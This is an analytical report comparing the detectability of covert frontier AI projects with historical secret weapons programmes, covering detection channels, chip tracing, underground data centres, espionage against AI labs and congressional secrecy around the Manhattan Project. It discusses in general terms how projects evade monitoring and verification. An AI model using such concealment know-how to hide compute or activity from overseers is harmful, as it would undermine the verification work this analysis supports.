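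No public document shows that a foreign intelligence service knew about the prototype before December 2025, but none rules it out. A service with a source inside the laboratory would have had good reason to stay silent.

The American government's later statements add to the uncertainty. DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there, nor any part specially designed for one. American officials declined to show their evidence because the information was sensitive. They may have had good intelligence about a smuggled machine, or they may have mistaken a Chinese prototype with salvaged ASML parts for an ASML machine.

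ASML's defence also shows that a foreign supplier can be a useful detection channel. The company's EUV machines weigh about 180 tonnes, exist in small numbers and need constant servicing, so it argues that nobody could move one, let alone run it, without ASML knowing. China's security services could not block this channel, because a Dutch company holds the records and employs the service engineers. The channel fails only for machines that ASML did not make.

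### What sponsorship costs

Each form of state help brings more people into the secret. Someone has to issue the false identity cards, alter the import figures, instruct the bank and tell the air regulator to stay away. Suppose that 3,000 people each know enough to expose a project, and that their decisions are independent. For the project to have an even chance of staying secret for six years, each person's chance of exposing it in a given year can be only about 1 in 26,000. If the managers isolate the teams so well that only 100 people know enough, that chance can be as high as about 1 in 870. Isolation makes the secret much easier to keep, but it also prevents engineers from learning from one another.

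Experts are hard to replace and fairly easy to list. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the knowledge to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip manufacture. They suggest tracking these people under an international agreement to confirm that none is working on a covert national project. Even without an agreement, a rival could notice if several well-known researchers stopped publishing and named no new employer.

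*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that whistleblowers could be effective because people involved in a secret training run may themselves worry about superintelligence. The Shenzhen engineers had no comparable fear about a lithography machine. But people who choose to join a secret AI project are probably less worried than their colleagues who refuse, and patriotism or fear of a rival may outweigh their doubts.

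State involvement gives rivals more reason to look. An intelligence agency may spend little time on a secret company project, while a secret government project aimed at military advantage could become its highest priority. In the five-channel example, a rival that lost three channels could restore its original 67% chance of noticing within a year by raising the detection chance of each remaining channel from 20% to about 43%. That is a large increase, but more satellite time, better-paid informants and more analysts might achieve some of it.

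Large organisations also leave traces through routine work. Taipei Times (2025) carried a Reuters report on a researcher at the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, who analysed several hundred tenders that the Chinese military's procurement network issued over six months of 2025. Reuters also searched tenders and patents itself, and found that organisations affiliated with the military wanted Huawei chips and were using them. These projects were not secret, and the most sensitive purchases presumably never appear in a public tender. But an army that buys so much openly has to judge correctly every time which purchases to hide.

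Sponsors may even want publicity. In October 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reported that the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex had unveiled a prototype EUV light source and promised a commercial version within three to five years. The prototype's reported performance was far below what chipmakers need. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thought such announcements might be meant to persuade Washington that its export restrictions were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University added that state-backed projects have to show results and attract funding.

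An agency with a secret AI programme would face some of the same temptations, because a programme nobody knows about can't impress a rival or win a public argument over budgets. But exaggerated announcements can also protect a real secret, since foreign analysts who have seen many empty claims may dismiss a true one.

### Beijing Military City

Military land keeps out neighbours and journalists, but it is also where foreign satellites look first. *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, May 2026) used satellite images to reveal a sprawling network of military sites. Another military site, covering roughly 1,500 acres, is under construction about 30 kilometres south-west of central Beijing. According to AsiaNews' *A military command centre 10 times larger than the Pentagon* (2025), American intelligence believes that it will be a wartime command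 centre with bunkers for China's leaders. The authorities ban drones and photography there, but satellite images date the main construction to mid-2024, according to the Ukrainian outlet Babel's summary of the original Financial Times report.

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests that this complex, known as Beijing Military City, could hide a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as human-level intelligence. He argues in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a command centre would explain the guards and the digging, that the site has plenty of room, and that nearby water could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. He adds that frontier training works best in one place, so a government that wanted AGI would want a very large site.

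Webster presents this as a possibility and says that there is "no public evidence" of large AI computing facilities there, based on his own preliminary, non-specialist review. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025), his other article on the subject, has only one sentence on the idea, which says that China "may be considering" such a use for the complex. It also finds little public evidence that the Chinese state sees an AGI breakthrough as a threat that calls for extreme measures.

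His argument establishes that the site would be suitable, as many large, guarded places would be. He also notes that a government committed to such a programme would conceal the evidence. That is reasonable, but it means that finding nothing hardly counts against the idea. How much it should count depends on how good the search was. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with a 10% belief that the complex houses a huge data centre. If a search with an 80% chance of detecting the data centre, if it were there, finds nothing, that belief should fall to about 2%. If the chance of detection were 20%, the belief should fall only to about 8%. A non-specialist's review of public images is probably closer to the weaker search, while an American agency with better satellites could run the stronger one.

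Chips in a bunker still need a heavy power supply and still give off heat, so specialists could look for both. They would probably also have several more years to look. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long. At that rate, a gigawatt-scale site would take six to ten years instead of two, so one begun in mid-2024 would open between 2030 and 2034.

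## How long did earlier secret weapons programmes stay hidden?

Outsiders cannot yet check what China is building under Beijing Military City, but they know a good deal about several older weapons programmes because scientists defected, inspectors got inside or the government lost a war. Iraq, the Soviet Union, Iran and Syria all hid weapons work from foreign intelligence services that were looking for it.

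In the table, a programme or site counts as confirmed from the date a foreign government or international inspectors first had direct evidence of it. Some starting dates are approximate.

| Programme or site | Work began | Strong foreign suspicion | Confirmation | Time to confirmation | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment | 1982 | Spring 1991 | July 1991 | 9 years | A defector, then inspectors |
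| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | 1974 | 1979–80 | October 1989 | 15 years | A defector |
| Iran's centrifuge programme | 1985 | 1991 | February 2003 | 18 years | A purchase, exiles, then inspectors |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2001 | August 2002 or earlier | February 2003 | 2 years | An exiled opposition group |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 | Before 2009; exact date secret | September 2009 | 3 years | Western intelligence |
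| Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | 2005 | Spring 2007 | 6 years | Satellite images, then photographs from inside |

The three programmes stayed hidden for 9 to 18 years, and the three individual sites for two to six.

### Iraq's calutrons

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and bomb-makers normally want about 90%. Iraq set out to raise that share, or enrich uranium, after Israeli aircraft bombed its Osirak reactor in June 1981. It relied mainly on calutrons, large machines used in the Manhattan Project to separate uranium atoms by weight in a magnetic field.

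*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) estimates that Iraq spent $5 billion to $10 billion on its nuclear effort between 1981 and 1991 and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Iraq kept the work inside state industry. It also bought foreign parts without telling the suppliers what they were for, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*.

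Western governments knew that Iraq might want a bomb, but expected it to take a different route from the one it chose. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) quotes a 1983 CIA assessment that found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq. The agency thought Iraq could build a weapon by the 1990s only if a foreign country supplied a large reactor. American analysts had also dismissed calutrons as too slow and inefficient, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Gsponer, a physicist in Geneva, writes in *Iraq's calutrons* (2001) that he worked out Iraq's choice of method in 1979, but he did not write a report on it until 1995, four years after inspectors had found the machines.

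Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The ceasefire terms of 1991 gave UN inspectors far wider powers than usual. Iraq cooperated at first and showed them the pits where it had put its declared nuclear material. Then an Iraqi engineer defected and told American officials that a large set of calutrons, electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium, had survived the bombing. When inspectors followed up in June, Iraqi officials denied them access, according to the IAEA (1992), the UN's nuclear watchdog. On 28 June the inspectors photographed lorries carrying calutron parts away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in July, and inspectors supervised the destruction of its equipment.

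Iraq had produced very little by then. It declared 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2% and 685 grams enriched to 3%, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*. Together these contained about 67 grams of uranium-235, less than 0.3% of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Eight large separators were running at Tarmiya, the main calutron plant, and Iraq was preparing to install 17 more. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, so they must have assumed that it would finish its plants on time. Even if Iraq had needed several years longer than they estimated, no foreign government was on course to find the calutrons first.

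### Why safeguards missed the calutrons

The IAEA had inspected Iraq regularly throughout the 1980s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare the facilities where they keep nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites. Inspectors then measure the material to check that none has gone missing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that inspectors take enough samples to have a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. The IAEA has no comparable method of finding secret facilities, so there is no such figure for them.

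Iraq fed its calutrons with undeclared uranium, so it did not need to divert any from its declared stocks. The calutrons were in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. Some of those buildings were at Tuwaitha, where Iraq made its 640 grams in the same complex as a research reactor under safeguards. Inspectors could have correctly checked every declared gram there and still have missed the calutrons.

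The gap was partly a political choice. When governments designed the system, many would have seen short-notice or unannounced inspections as a violation of their sovereignty. Iraq's near success changed their minds, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each country can choose to accept.

A country that accepts the Additional Protocol has to declare much more, including its uranium mines, its centrifuge factories, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and every other building at its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country. If the government says it cannot let them in, it has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way, such as at a neighbouring location.

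With these rights, inspectors could have entered the other buildings at Tuwaitha. They probably would not have found Tarmiya without a tip, since inspectors still need a reason to choose one place over another. Baker concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies are irreplaceable. Inspectors can also make an agency's suspicion credible to other governments, which may not trust secret evidence from a rival.

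Safeguards without the Additional Protocol also missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria. Baker knows of no country that has built or run a secret enrichment plant or reactor while the protocol applied, but warns that this record is short and the system is almost untested. The system is also slow. In 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 countries with a protocol in force for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

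### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union founded Biopreparat in 1974, two years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but provides for no inspectors. Biopreparat appeared to be a civilian producer of vaccines and medicines, and it did make some, but it also developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said it had about 40 sites and more than 30,000 staff.

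In April 1979 anthrax escaped from an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Even proof of an accident at the army laboratory would not have revealed Biopreparat, a much larger network with a civilian cover. Satellites could photograph Biopreparat's buildings, but a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

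Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The British and American governments raised his account privately with the Soviet leadership, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, so outsiders could not confirm that all the work had ended.

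### Natanz and Fordow

Iran began secret work in 1985 on centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. It developed them in a Tehran workshop disguised as a watch factory. The first known clue reached a foreign government in 1991, when Italian intelligence reported that Sharif University in Tehran had ordered a ring magnet, suitable for a centrifuge, from an Austrian company, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*. Such a magnet has other uses, and another 11 years passed before anyone publicly identified a plant.

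In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed a large site under construction near Natanz. Foreign intelligence agencies may already have known about it, and may even have given the group the information. The head of the IAEA visited in February 2003 and saw the beginnings of a plant for more than 50,000 centrifuges, much of it underground. Iran had not yet put any uranium into the plant. The rules that then applied to Iran did not require it to declare a new plant until six months before introducing uranium, so the most alarming part of the discovery, the undeclared plant, was not clearly a violation.

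Iran built its second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain at a military base near Qom. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, apparently because it had realised that the American, British and French governments knew. The leaders of those countries announced the plant publicly four days later. Their governments had been watching the site for some time, so it was secret for less than the three years given in the table.

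Fordow is also a partial exception to the Additional Protocol's clean record. Satellite images show construction there between 2002 and 2004, and Iran voluntarily applied the protocol from late 2003 until early 2006. Iran said it chose the site for enrichment only in 2007. If that is true, Iran had nothing nuclear to declare there before then.

Natanz and Fordow were both discovered before Iran had started enriching uranium there, so other governments had time to act. They negotiated a pause, imposed sanctions and sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, and in 2015 they reached an agreement that limited the programme for a few years. These measures did not end the dispute, and the United States bombed both sites in June 2025, nearly 16 years after the announcement about Fordow.

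A secret site is hard to find without a lead. The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility* points out that Iran is very large and that most countries have few satellites, so a search usually depends on specific information about a site. Epoch AI's search for data centres in Mississippi also began with a lead, in this case a newspaper report.

### Al Kibar

Syria started building a reactor near the Euphrates in about 2001, with help from North Korea. The design closely resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which makes plutonium, one of the two main materials for nuclear weapons. Syria enclosed the reactor in a plain, square building in a desert valley and placed no visible air defences around it.

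American officials described the discovery of Syria's secret reactor in a briefing in April 2008. By 2005 they had heard that Syrians and North Koreans were working together somewhere in the region, so they searched satellite images and noticed the building, but could not tell what it was. In spring 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside, reportedly from a Syrian official's computer, which showed the reactor.

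After seeing the photographs, American analysts were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, partly because they had not found a plant to extract the plutonium. President George W. Bush therefore declined to bomb it. Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007, before the reactor had started up. Syria cleared away the ruins, and the IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the building had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor.

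The United States discovered North Korea's own reactor sooner but responded much more slowly. Miller recounts that it spotted the Yongbyon reactor in 1982, two years after construction began, and realised in 1984 that the reactor was well suited to making plutonium. American officials became convinced only in 1989 that North Korea wanted a weapon. By the time they had organised international pressure in 1992, ten years after the first sighting, North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

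### How often were intelligence agencies right?

No public study appears to list every known covert programme and the date a foreign agency first detected it. Researchers have instead measured how accurately agencies judged the programmes they assessed.

Miller used declassified American assessments that the scholars Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount had compared with what later became known. He kept 60 assessments of 15 countries that really were pursuing nuclear weapons. The Americans underestimated a country's weapons programme 14.8% of the time when it was building or operating nuclear power reactors, and 51.5% of the time when it was not. Miller attributes the difference to the fact that a civilian nuclear industry buys regularly from foreign companies, gives spies visible targets and usually brings in inspectors.

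The extra attention did not make the assessments much more accurate. For countries with power reactors, 48.1% of assessments were overestimates, against 15.2% for the others. Agencies seem to have worried more about countries with a visible industry, sometimes wrongly. Across both groups, Miller's percentages imply that American assessments were right about 35% of the time, too low 35% and too high 30%.

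Alex Bollfrass reached a much more favourable result from British, American and German archives. He wrote on Good Authority, a political science website, that British and American estimates during the Cold War were correct well over 90% of the time, while half of the estimates by West and East German agencies were wrong. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

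The two studies probably differ mainly in what they count. Miller's figures cover only countries that were seeking a bomb. If Bollfrass also counted correct judgements that a country had no programme, that would help explain the high score, because such judgements are easy to make about most of the world. If 5 countries out of 100 had a secret programme, an agency that concluded none of them did would be right 95% of the time but would miss all five programmes. Miller's 51.5% is more relevant to whether a real programme would escape notice, though it comes only from documents that the American government chose to declassify.

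Bollfrass also found that agencies were less accurate about programmes that relied heavily on imports, even though foreign purchases should leave more evidence. British and American agencies watched the engineer A. Q. Khan import equipment for years and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Inspections were associated with better estimates, even when inspectors saw only declared sites.

Small enrichment plants that use centrifuges seem to be particularly hard to find. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines centrifuge development in twenty countries and concludes that the technology's properties make a secret programme enormously difficult to detect. According to MIT News, Kemp and his colleagues interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations. Miller infers from this work that most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected.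 Some of them were presumably friendly countries that no rival was watching closely, so a state that worries its neighbours may be less likely to escape detection.

### Missing programmes and imaginary ones

The table gives time lags only for programmes that were eventually discovered. Programmes that stayed secret to the end would have the longest lags, so the true average is higher than the table suggests. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the means of finding undeclared nuclear facilities were "either inadequate, or more often, do not exist", according to the Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*.

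Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes remain undiscovered. A state that builds a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to tell others about it, and of the ten countries widely believed to have acquired one, only Israel and South Africa were slow to do so. Governments also reveal secret programmes when their leaders or interests change, as happened in South Africa, Brazil and Libya. The wish for deterrence or prestige is less likely to bring a secret AI programme into the open, because a government could use a model for cyberattacks or weapons research for years and gain more by not disclosing it.

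The opposite error is to find a programme that does not exist. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the American and British governments said the country was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The American evidence included an order for aluminium tubes, which some analysts thought were for centrifuges. The tubes were for rockets, and after the war American investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Officials had good reason to doubt Iraq's denials after missing the calutrons, but this time the denials were true. Chips and cooling equipment have even more innocent uses than aluminium tubes, so it would be easy to make a similar mistake about AI.

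### Uranium and computing

Nuclear work leaves traces that ordinary industry does not. Inspectors found uranium particles at Al Kibar after Syria had buried the remains, and Baker describes similar particles at three sites in Iran that the government struggled to explain. A data centre leaves no comparable residue. Once the owner has removed the chips and erased the logs, inspectors would find a building with a large power supply but no sign of what the chips had computed.

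This difference matters more for proof than for discovery, because the nuclear samples came from places inspectors already suspected. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* noted in 2016 that nobody had deployed a robust system for sensing nuclear activity in the environment, because of high costs, technical limits and simple countermeasures. A large data centre may well be easier to notice from a distance than a centrifuge plant, since it uses far more power.

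However, finding a data centre is less informative than finding a nuclear facility. Baker notes that countries rarely have a peaceful reason to keep a nuclear facility undeclared, so finding one is strong evidence of a violation. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already exceeded 10 megawatts, and nearly all of them were used for lawful business. In this respect AI is closer to Biopreparat than to uranium enrichment, because the equipment is ordinary, the cover is a real industry, and the most useful witness is an insider.

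AI research may be even harder to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that developers came up with about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using fewer than eight H100-equivalents. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a frontier project would eventually need enough chips to be conspicuous.

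Those chips give today's watchers their main advantage over the nuclear inspectors of the 1980s. Iraq could dig up its own uranium and buy magnets and steel from many suppliers, but almost nobody can make an advanced AI chip without a handful of companies, which keep records of their customers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that careful tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which roughly limits the size of the largest hidden cluster. They think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule one out. Bollfrass's finding about import-heavy programmes is a reason not to rely too much on such records, although centrifuge parts came from far more suppliers than AI chips do. The Shenzhen lithography project also suggests the advantage may not last.

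The three sites in the table stayed hidden for a total of 11 years, which is about 0.27 exposures per site per year. At that rate, Gan's formula gives a 24% chance of exposure within one year, compared with 67% in the opening section's example. The chance over a three-month training run is 7%. Three sites are too few for a reliable rate, and the real rate was probably lower because the sample leaves out any site that nobody found.

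The IAEA sets its inspection intervals at one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a country could turn each kind of material into a weapon. Iran needed several years after the exposure of Natanz to produce enriched uranium there in quantity, and other governments used that time to negotiate and impose sanctions. A developer with chips already installed might need only a few months to finish a model. It could then copy the model and store it almost anywhere, since the weights of a large model fit in a suitcase. A state can also store finished warheads almost anywhere, and the National Academies point out that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of nuclear weapons.

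## Can a project be secret at home and known abroad?

Iraq, Iran and Syria hid their weapons work from foreigners, while their own leaders knew about it. The United States came close to the opposite during the Second World War, when it kept the atomic bomb secret from nearly all of Congress while Soviet spies were copying the design.

A domestic regulator and a foreign intelligence service rely on different evidence, so either can know about a project without the other:

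| | A rival knows | No rival knows |
|---|---|---|
| Home authorities know | xAI's Colossus, which has permit files and shows up in satellite images | China's EUV prototype in early 2025, if no foreign service had found it |
| Home authorities do not know | The design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, if the home authority is Congress | A small training run above a legal threshold that the developer never reports |

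Suppose a regulator has a 60% chance of learning about a project within a year and a foreign rival has a 30% chance. If the two chances are independent, there is an 18% chance that both find out, a 42% chance that only the regulator does, a 12% chance that only the rival does, and a 28% chance that neither does. In practice the chances are linked. Both can read permits that a county puts online, while if the state sponsors the project, the home government knows everything about it and the rival loses some of its ways of finding out.

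### How the money got through Congress

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the US Army's wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, from 1942. It cost about $2 billion and employed more than 125,000 people at its peak, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project*. President Franklin Roosevelt approved it on the advice of Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, and apparently consulted no one else. Wellerstein can easily imagine that wider consultation would have delayed or prevented the project, so its leaders had reason to fear questions.

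At first the Army paid for the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had voted for its Corps of Engineers and for a vague budget item called "Expediting Production". By 1944 officials wanted more, and they privately asked congressional leaders to hide $800 million under "Expediting Production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson says only seven or eight members knew what the money was for. One senator was invited to the secret meeting by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to tell even his staff. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no questions about the item.

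More members of Congress knew that something large was going on, but most members could not find out its purpose. Robert Patterson, the under-secretary of war, described the problem in February 1945 in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*. He and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had told a House subcommittee in closed session that a secret project accounted for some of the Army's large requests. Patterson had just told another subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, and had declined to answer several other questions. Members also heard rumours of waste from their constituents.

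Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee on waste in war spending, was one of those who asked. When his committee wanted to visit the plutonium works near Pasco, Washington, the War Department refused. *Truman* (2005), an unsigned blog post, reproduces what it presents as a transcript of a call between Truman and Secretary of War Henry Stimson on 17 June 1943. In it, Stimson told Truman that the plant was "part of a very important secret development". Truman dropped the matter. The Atomic Heritage Foundation attributes this to Stimson's high reputation in Congress.

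Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who inspected military sites at his own expense, was harder to put off. In February 1945 he threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson recommended showing him the costs of land, housing and roads. He also recommended letting congressional leaders choose two senators and two congressmen known for their discretion to tour the main sites. Engel and a few colleagues eventually visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

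Truman became vice-president in January 1945 and still received no full briefing on the Manhattan Project. An earlier vice-president, Henry Wallace, had sat on the project's Top Policy Group in 1941, as Smyth recorded in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, so the office did not automatically exclude him. Roosevelt died on 12 April, and Stimson mentioned the project to Truman soon afterwards. On 24 April, Stimson asked to discuss "a highly secret matter" (*Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*, 1945), and he and Groves briefed Truman the next day. They had a 23-page report and at most 45 minutes, and Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new material in that time.

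### What Moscow had by then

By February 1943, American counterintelligence agents knew that Soviet officials were receiving information about atomic work at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Truman was briefed on the project 26 months later.

The most useful spies worked at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee in the British team, and Ted Hall, an American physicist who offered to spy for the Soviets at 19, separately passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Having two sources reassured Moscow that the design was not American disinformation. Both men also described ways of enriching uranium. Other spies supplied a tiny sample of uranium-235, part of a bomb's triggering mechanism and plans for Oak Ridge. Altogether Moscow received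 about 10,000 pages of technical material, although Soviet spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's workforce.

The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of an American one. The historian David Holloway estimates that without spying, the Soviet Union would have needed until 1951 or 1952 to build a bomb. Another historian, Michael Gordin, is less sure that the spying saved time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data laboriously, but he accepts that it removed a lot of uncertainty.

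Groves's staff did not realise how many secrets they had lost to spies. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that their internal history, written in 1944, credited "prompt action" with preventing any substantial leak to foreign spies. Stalin already knew about the new weapon when Truman told him of it in July 1945, but Groves's staff learned of the spying at Los Alamos only late that summer, after the war had ended.

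### Did Groves fear Congress more than spies?

In a 2021 book on nuclear secrecy, Wellerstein writes that Groves particularly worried about Congress discovering the Manhattan Project's budget, because it might cut off the money or investigate the project's leaders after the war. At later hearings on atomic spying, Groves argued that his security system had mainly aimed to prevent leaks and indiscretions, not to root out disloyal staff. After briefing Truman, he noted with obvious relief that the president "did not show any concern" about the spending.

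But the general was answering for spies he had missed, so he had an obvious reason to say that his system was designed for something else. His security staff did pursue Soviet agents. The National Counterintelligence Center describes eleven branch offices, permanent surveillance squads, and undercover agents in laboratories and plants. These agents broke up Soviet contacts at Berkeley and, with the FBI, at a laboratory in Chicago. Keeping teams apart, as Huawei later did in Shenzhen, also helped against both threats.

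Groves put speed ahead of both concerns. He cleared the physicist Robert Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos despite Oppenheimer's past links with communists, because he considered him "absolutely essential". The project needed the best physicists quickly, so it could not reject everyone with suspect friends. The FBI and army intelligence, which shared the job of catching spies, were also hostile to each other.

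We also can't tell from the outcome whether Groves took Congress or spies more seriously. Congressmen were easier to keep out, because soldiers could stop them at the gate, while Fuchs, a Soviet spy, had a pass. Fear of Congress clearly influenced the project's secrecy, but the evidence that it diverted effort from catching spies is weak.

The project was also less secret at home than its reputation suggests. Officials investigated more than 1,500 suspected leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). In March 1944 the Cleveland Press published an article that named Los Alamos and Oppenheimer and mentioned rumours of huge explosions. Groves stopped any follow-up and considered having the reporter drafted, until he learned that the man was in his sixties. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013)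 concludes that the project stayed hidden partly through luck.

### Unreleased models and foreign spies

During the Manhattan Project, part of the US government kept a secret from Congress. An AI company could similarly keep a model secret from its regulator. It could let only its own staff use the model, as Anthropic did with Model 2, and no federal law would require it to report the model or let officials test it. A foreign intelligence service that broke into the company's computers might then know more about the model than the home government did.

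In 2025 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, concluded that every leading AI data centre was vulnerable to Chinese espionage (Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). During a year of research, its analysts visited one large data centre with former special forces specialists and interviewed security officials and company insiders. They heard of one case in which attackers had stolen intellectual property from a top American company's AI data centre. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two weaknesses that could have let a state steal model weights, one of which remained unfixed for months after staff reported it internally.

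OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. Several researchers told Gladstone that security at leading laboratories had improved somewhat but was still far too weak to stop a state. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agreed that many problems remained. He said that criminal gangs had already gained access to Nvidia's intellectual property, and that Chinese intelligence services were much more capable.

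The analysts removed the technical details from the public version, and most of their witnesses are anonymous. None of the published incidents is a confirmed theft of an unreleased model. The study is therefore good evidence that a rival could know about a model the regulator has not examined, but not that this has happened.

The home government's counterintelligence service might discover such a theft and still not tell the regulator. American codebreakers identified Hall from Soviet cables after the war. He refused to confess, and the government chose not to prosecute him because a trial would have revealed that it could read the cables.

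Giving regulators more access would make a company less secret at home, but it could also give spies new targets. The risk depends on how officials use that access. A few vetted inspectors who test a model on the company's own computers give spies fewer openings than an agency that takes away a copy of the weights. Patterson's plan for a tour by four discreet legislators was an early compromise of this kind.

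### Data centres in other countries

When a company trains a model abroad, the evidence is split between governments. The home regulator no longer has access to building permits and meter readings, and it can't send an inspector to the site on its own authority. It can still question the company's managers and read its accounts. The host state has the local records and the right to enter the building, but it may have no AI law and little interest in another country's compute thresholds.

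The firm that operates the data centre can give its own government some of this information. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that international law lets a state claim authority over its companies abroad, and that operators could keep records and check what AI developers say about their computing. The paper covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects, worth $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 56% by value.

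These figures are rough because investment is only a proxy for computing power, the data end in the third quarter of 2024, and China and some other countries underreport their projects. The researchers also could not identify an operator for 53% of projects, which made up 36% of the value, so the American share of the sample's value could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. A legal claim also does not guarantee control, because the host state may have a competing claim and the operator may resist.

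Even so, a host country may have less authority over its data centres than their location suggests. Richardson and colleagues identified a domestic operator for only 11% of the value. An American operator still has legal duties to the US government when its customer is Chinese. The United States is then watching from abroad with some of a regulator's powers, which it would not have at a Chinese-run site.

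Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, also warn about colocation, in which several companies rent space in the same building. American and Chinese firms are competing for scarce space in Southeast Asia, and landlords rarely tell tenants who else is there. A tenant or technician with regular access could tamper with another company's equipment, though Shah and Feldman cite no confirmed case. They report that shared buildings make up more than 90% of public data centres but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, so most of the very largest clusters probably don't share a building. The danger is greater for smaller training runs and for finished models run for customers on rented racks.

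American officials have fewer ways to deal with hidden AI development abroad than at home, and have abandoned some they had planned. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify who was using their servers to train AI. A January 2025 rule set security conditions for storing model weights. Shah and Feldman report that both efforts were effectively dead by September 2026.

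The Commerce Department's new rule on rented computing took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). American officials should also learn from licence applications where some of these chips are and who wants to use them. Owners who conceal their customers will not apply, and it is too early to know how many owners will comply.

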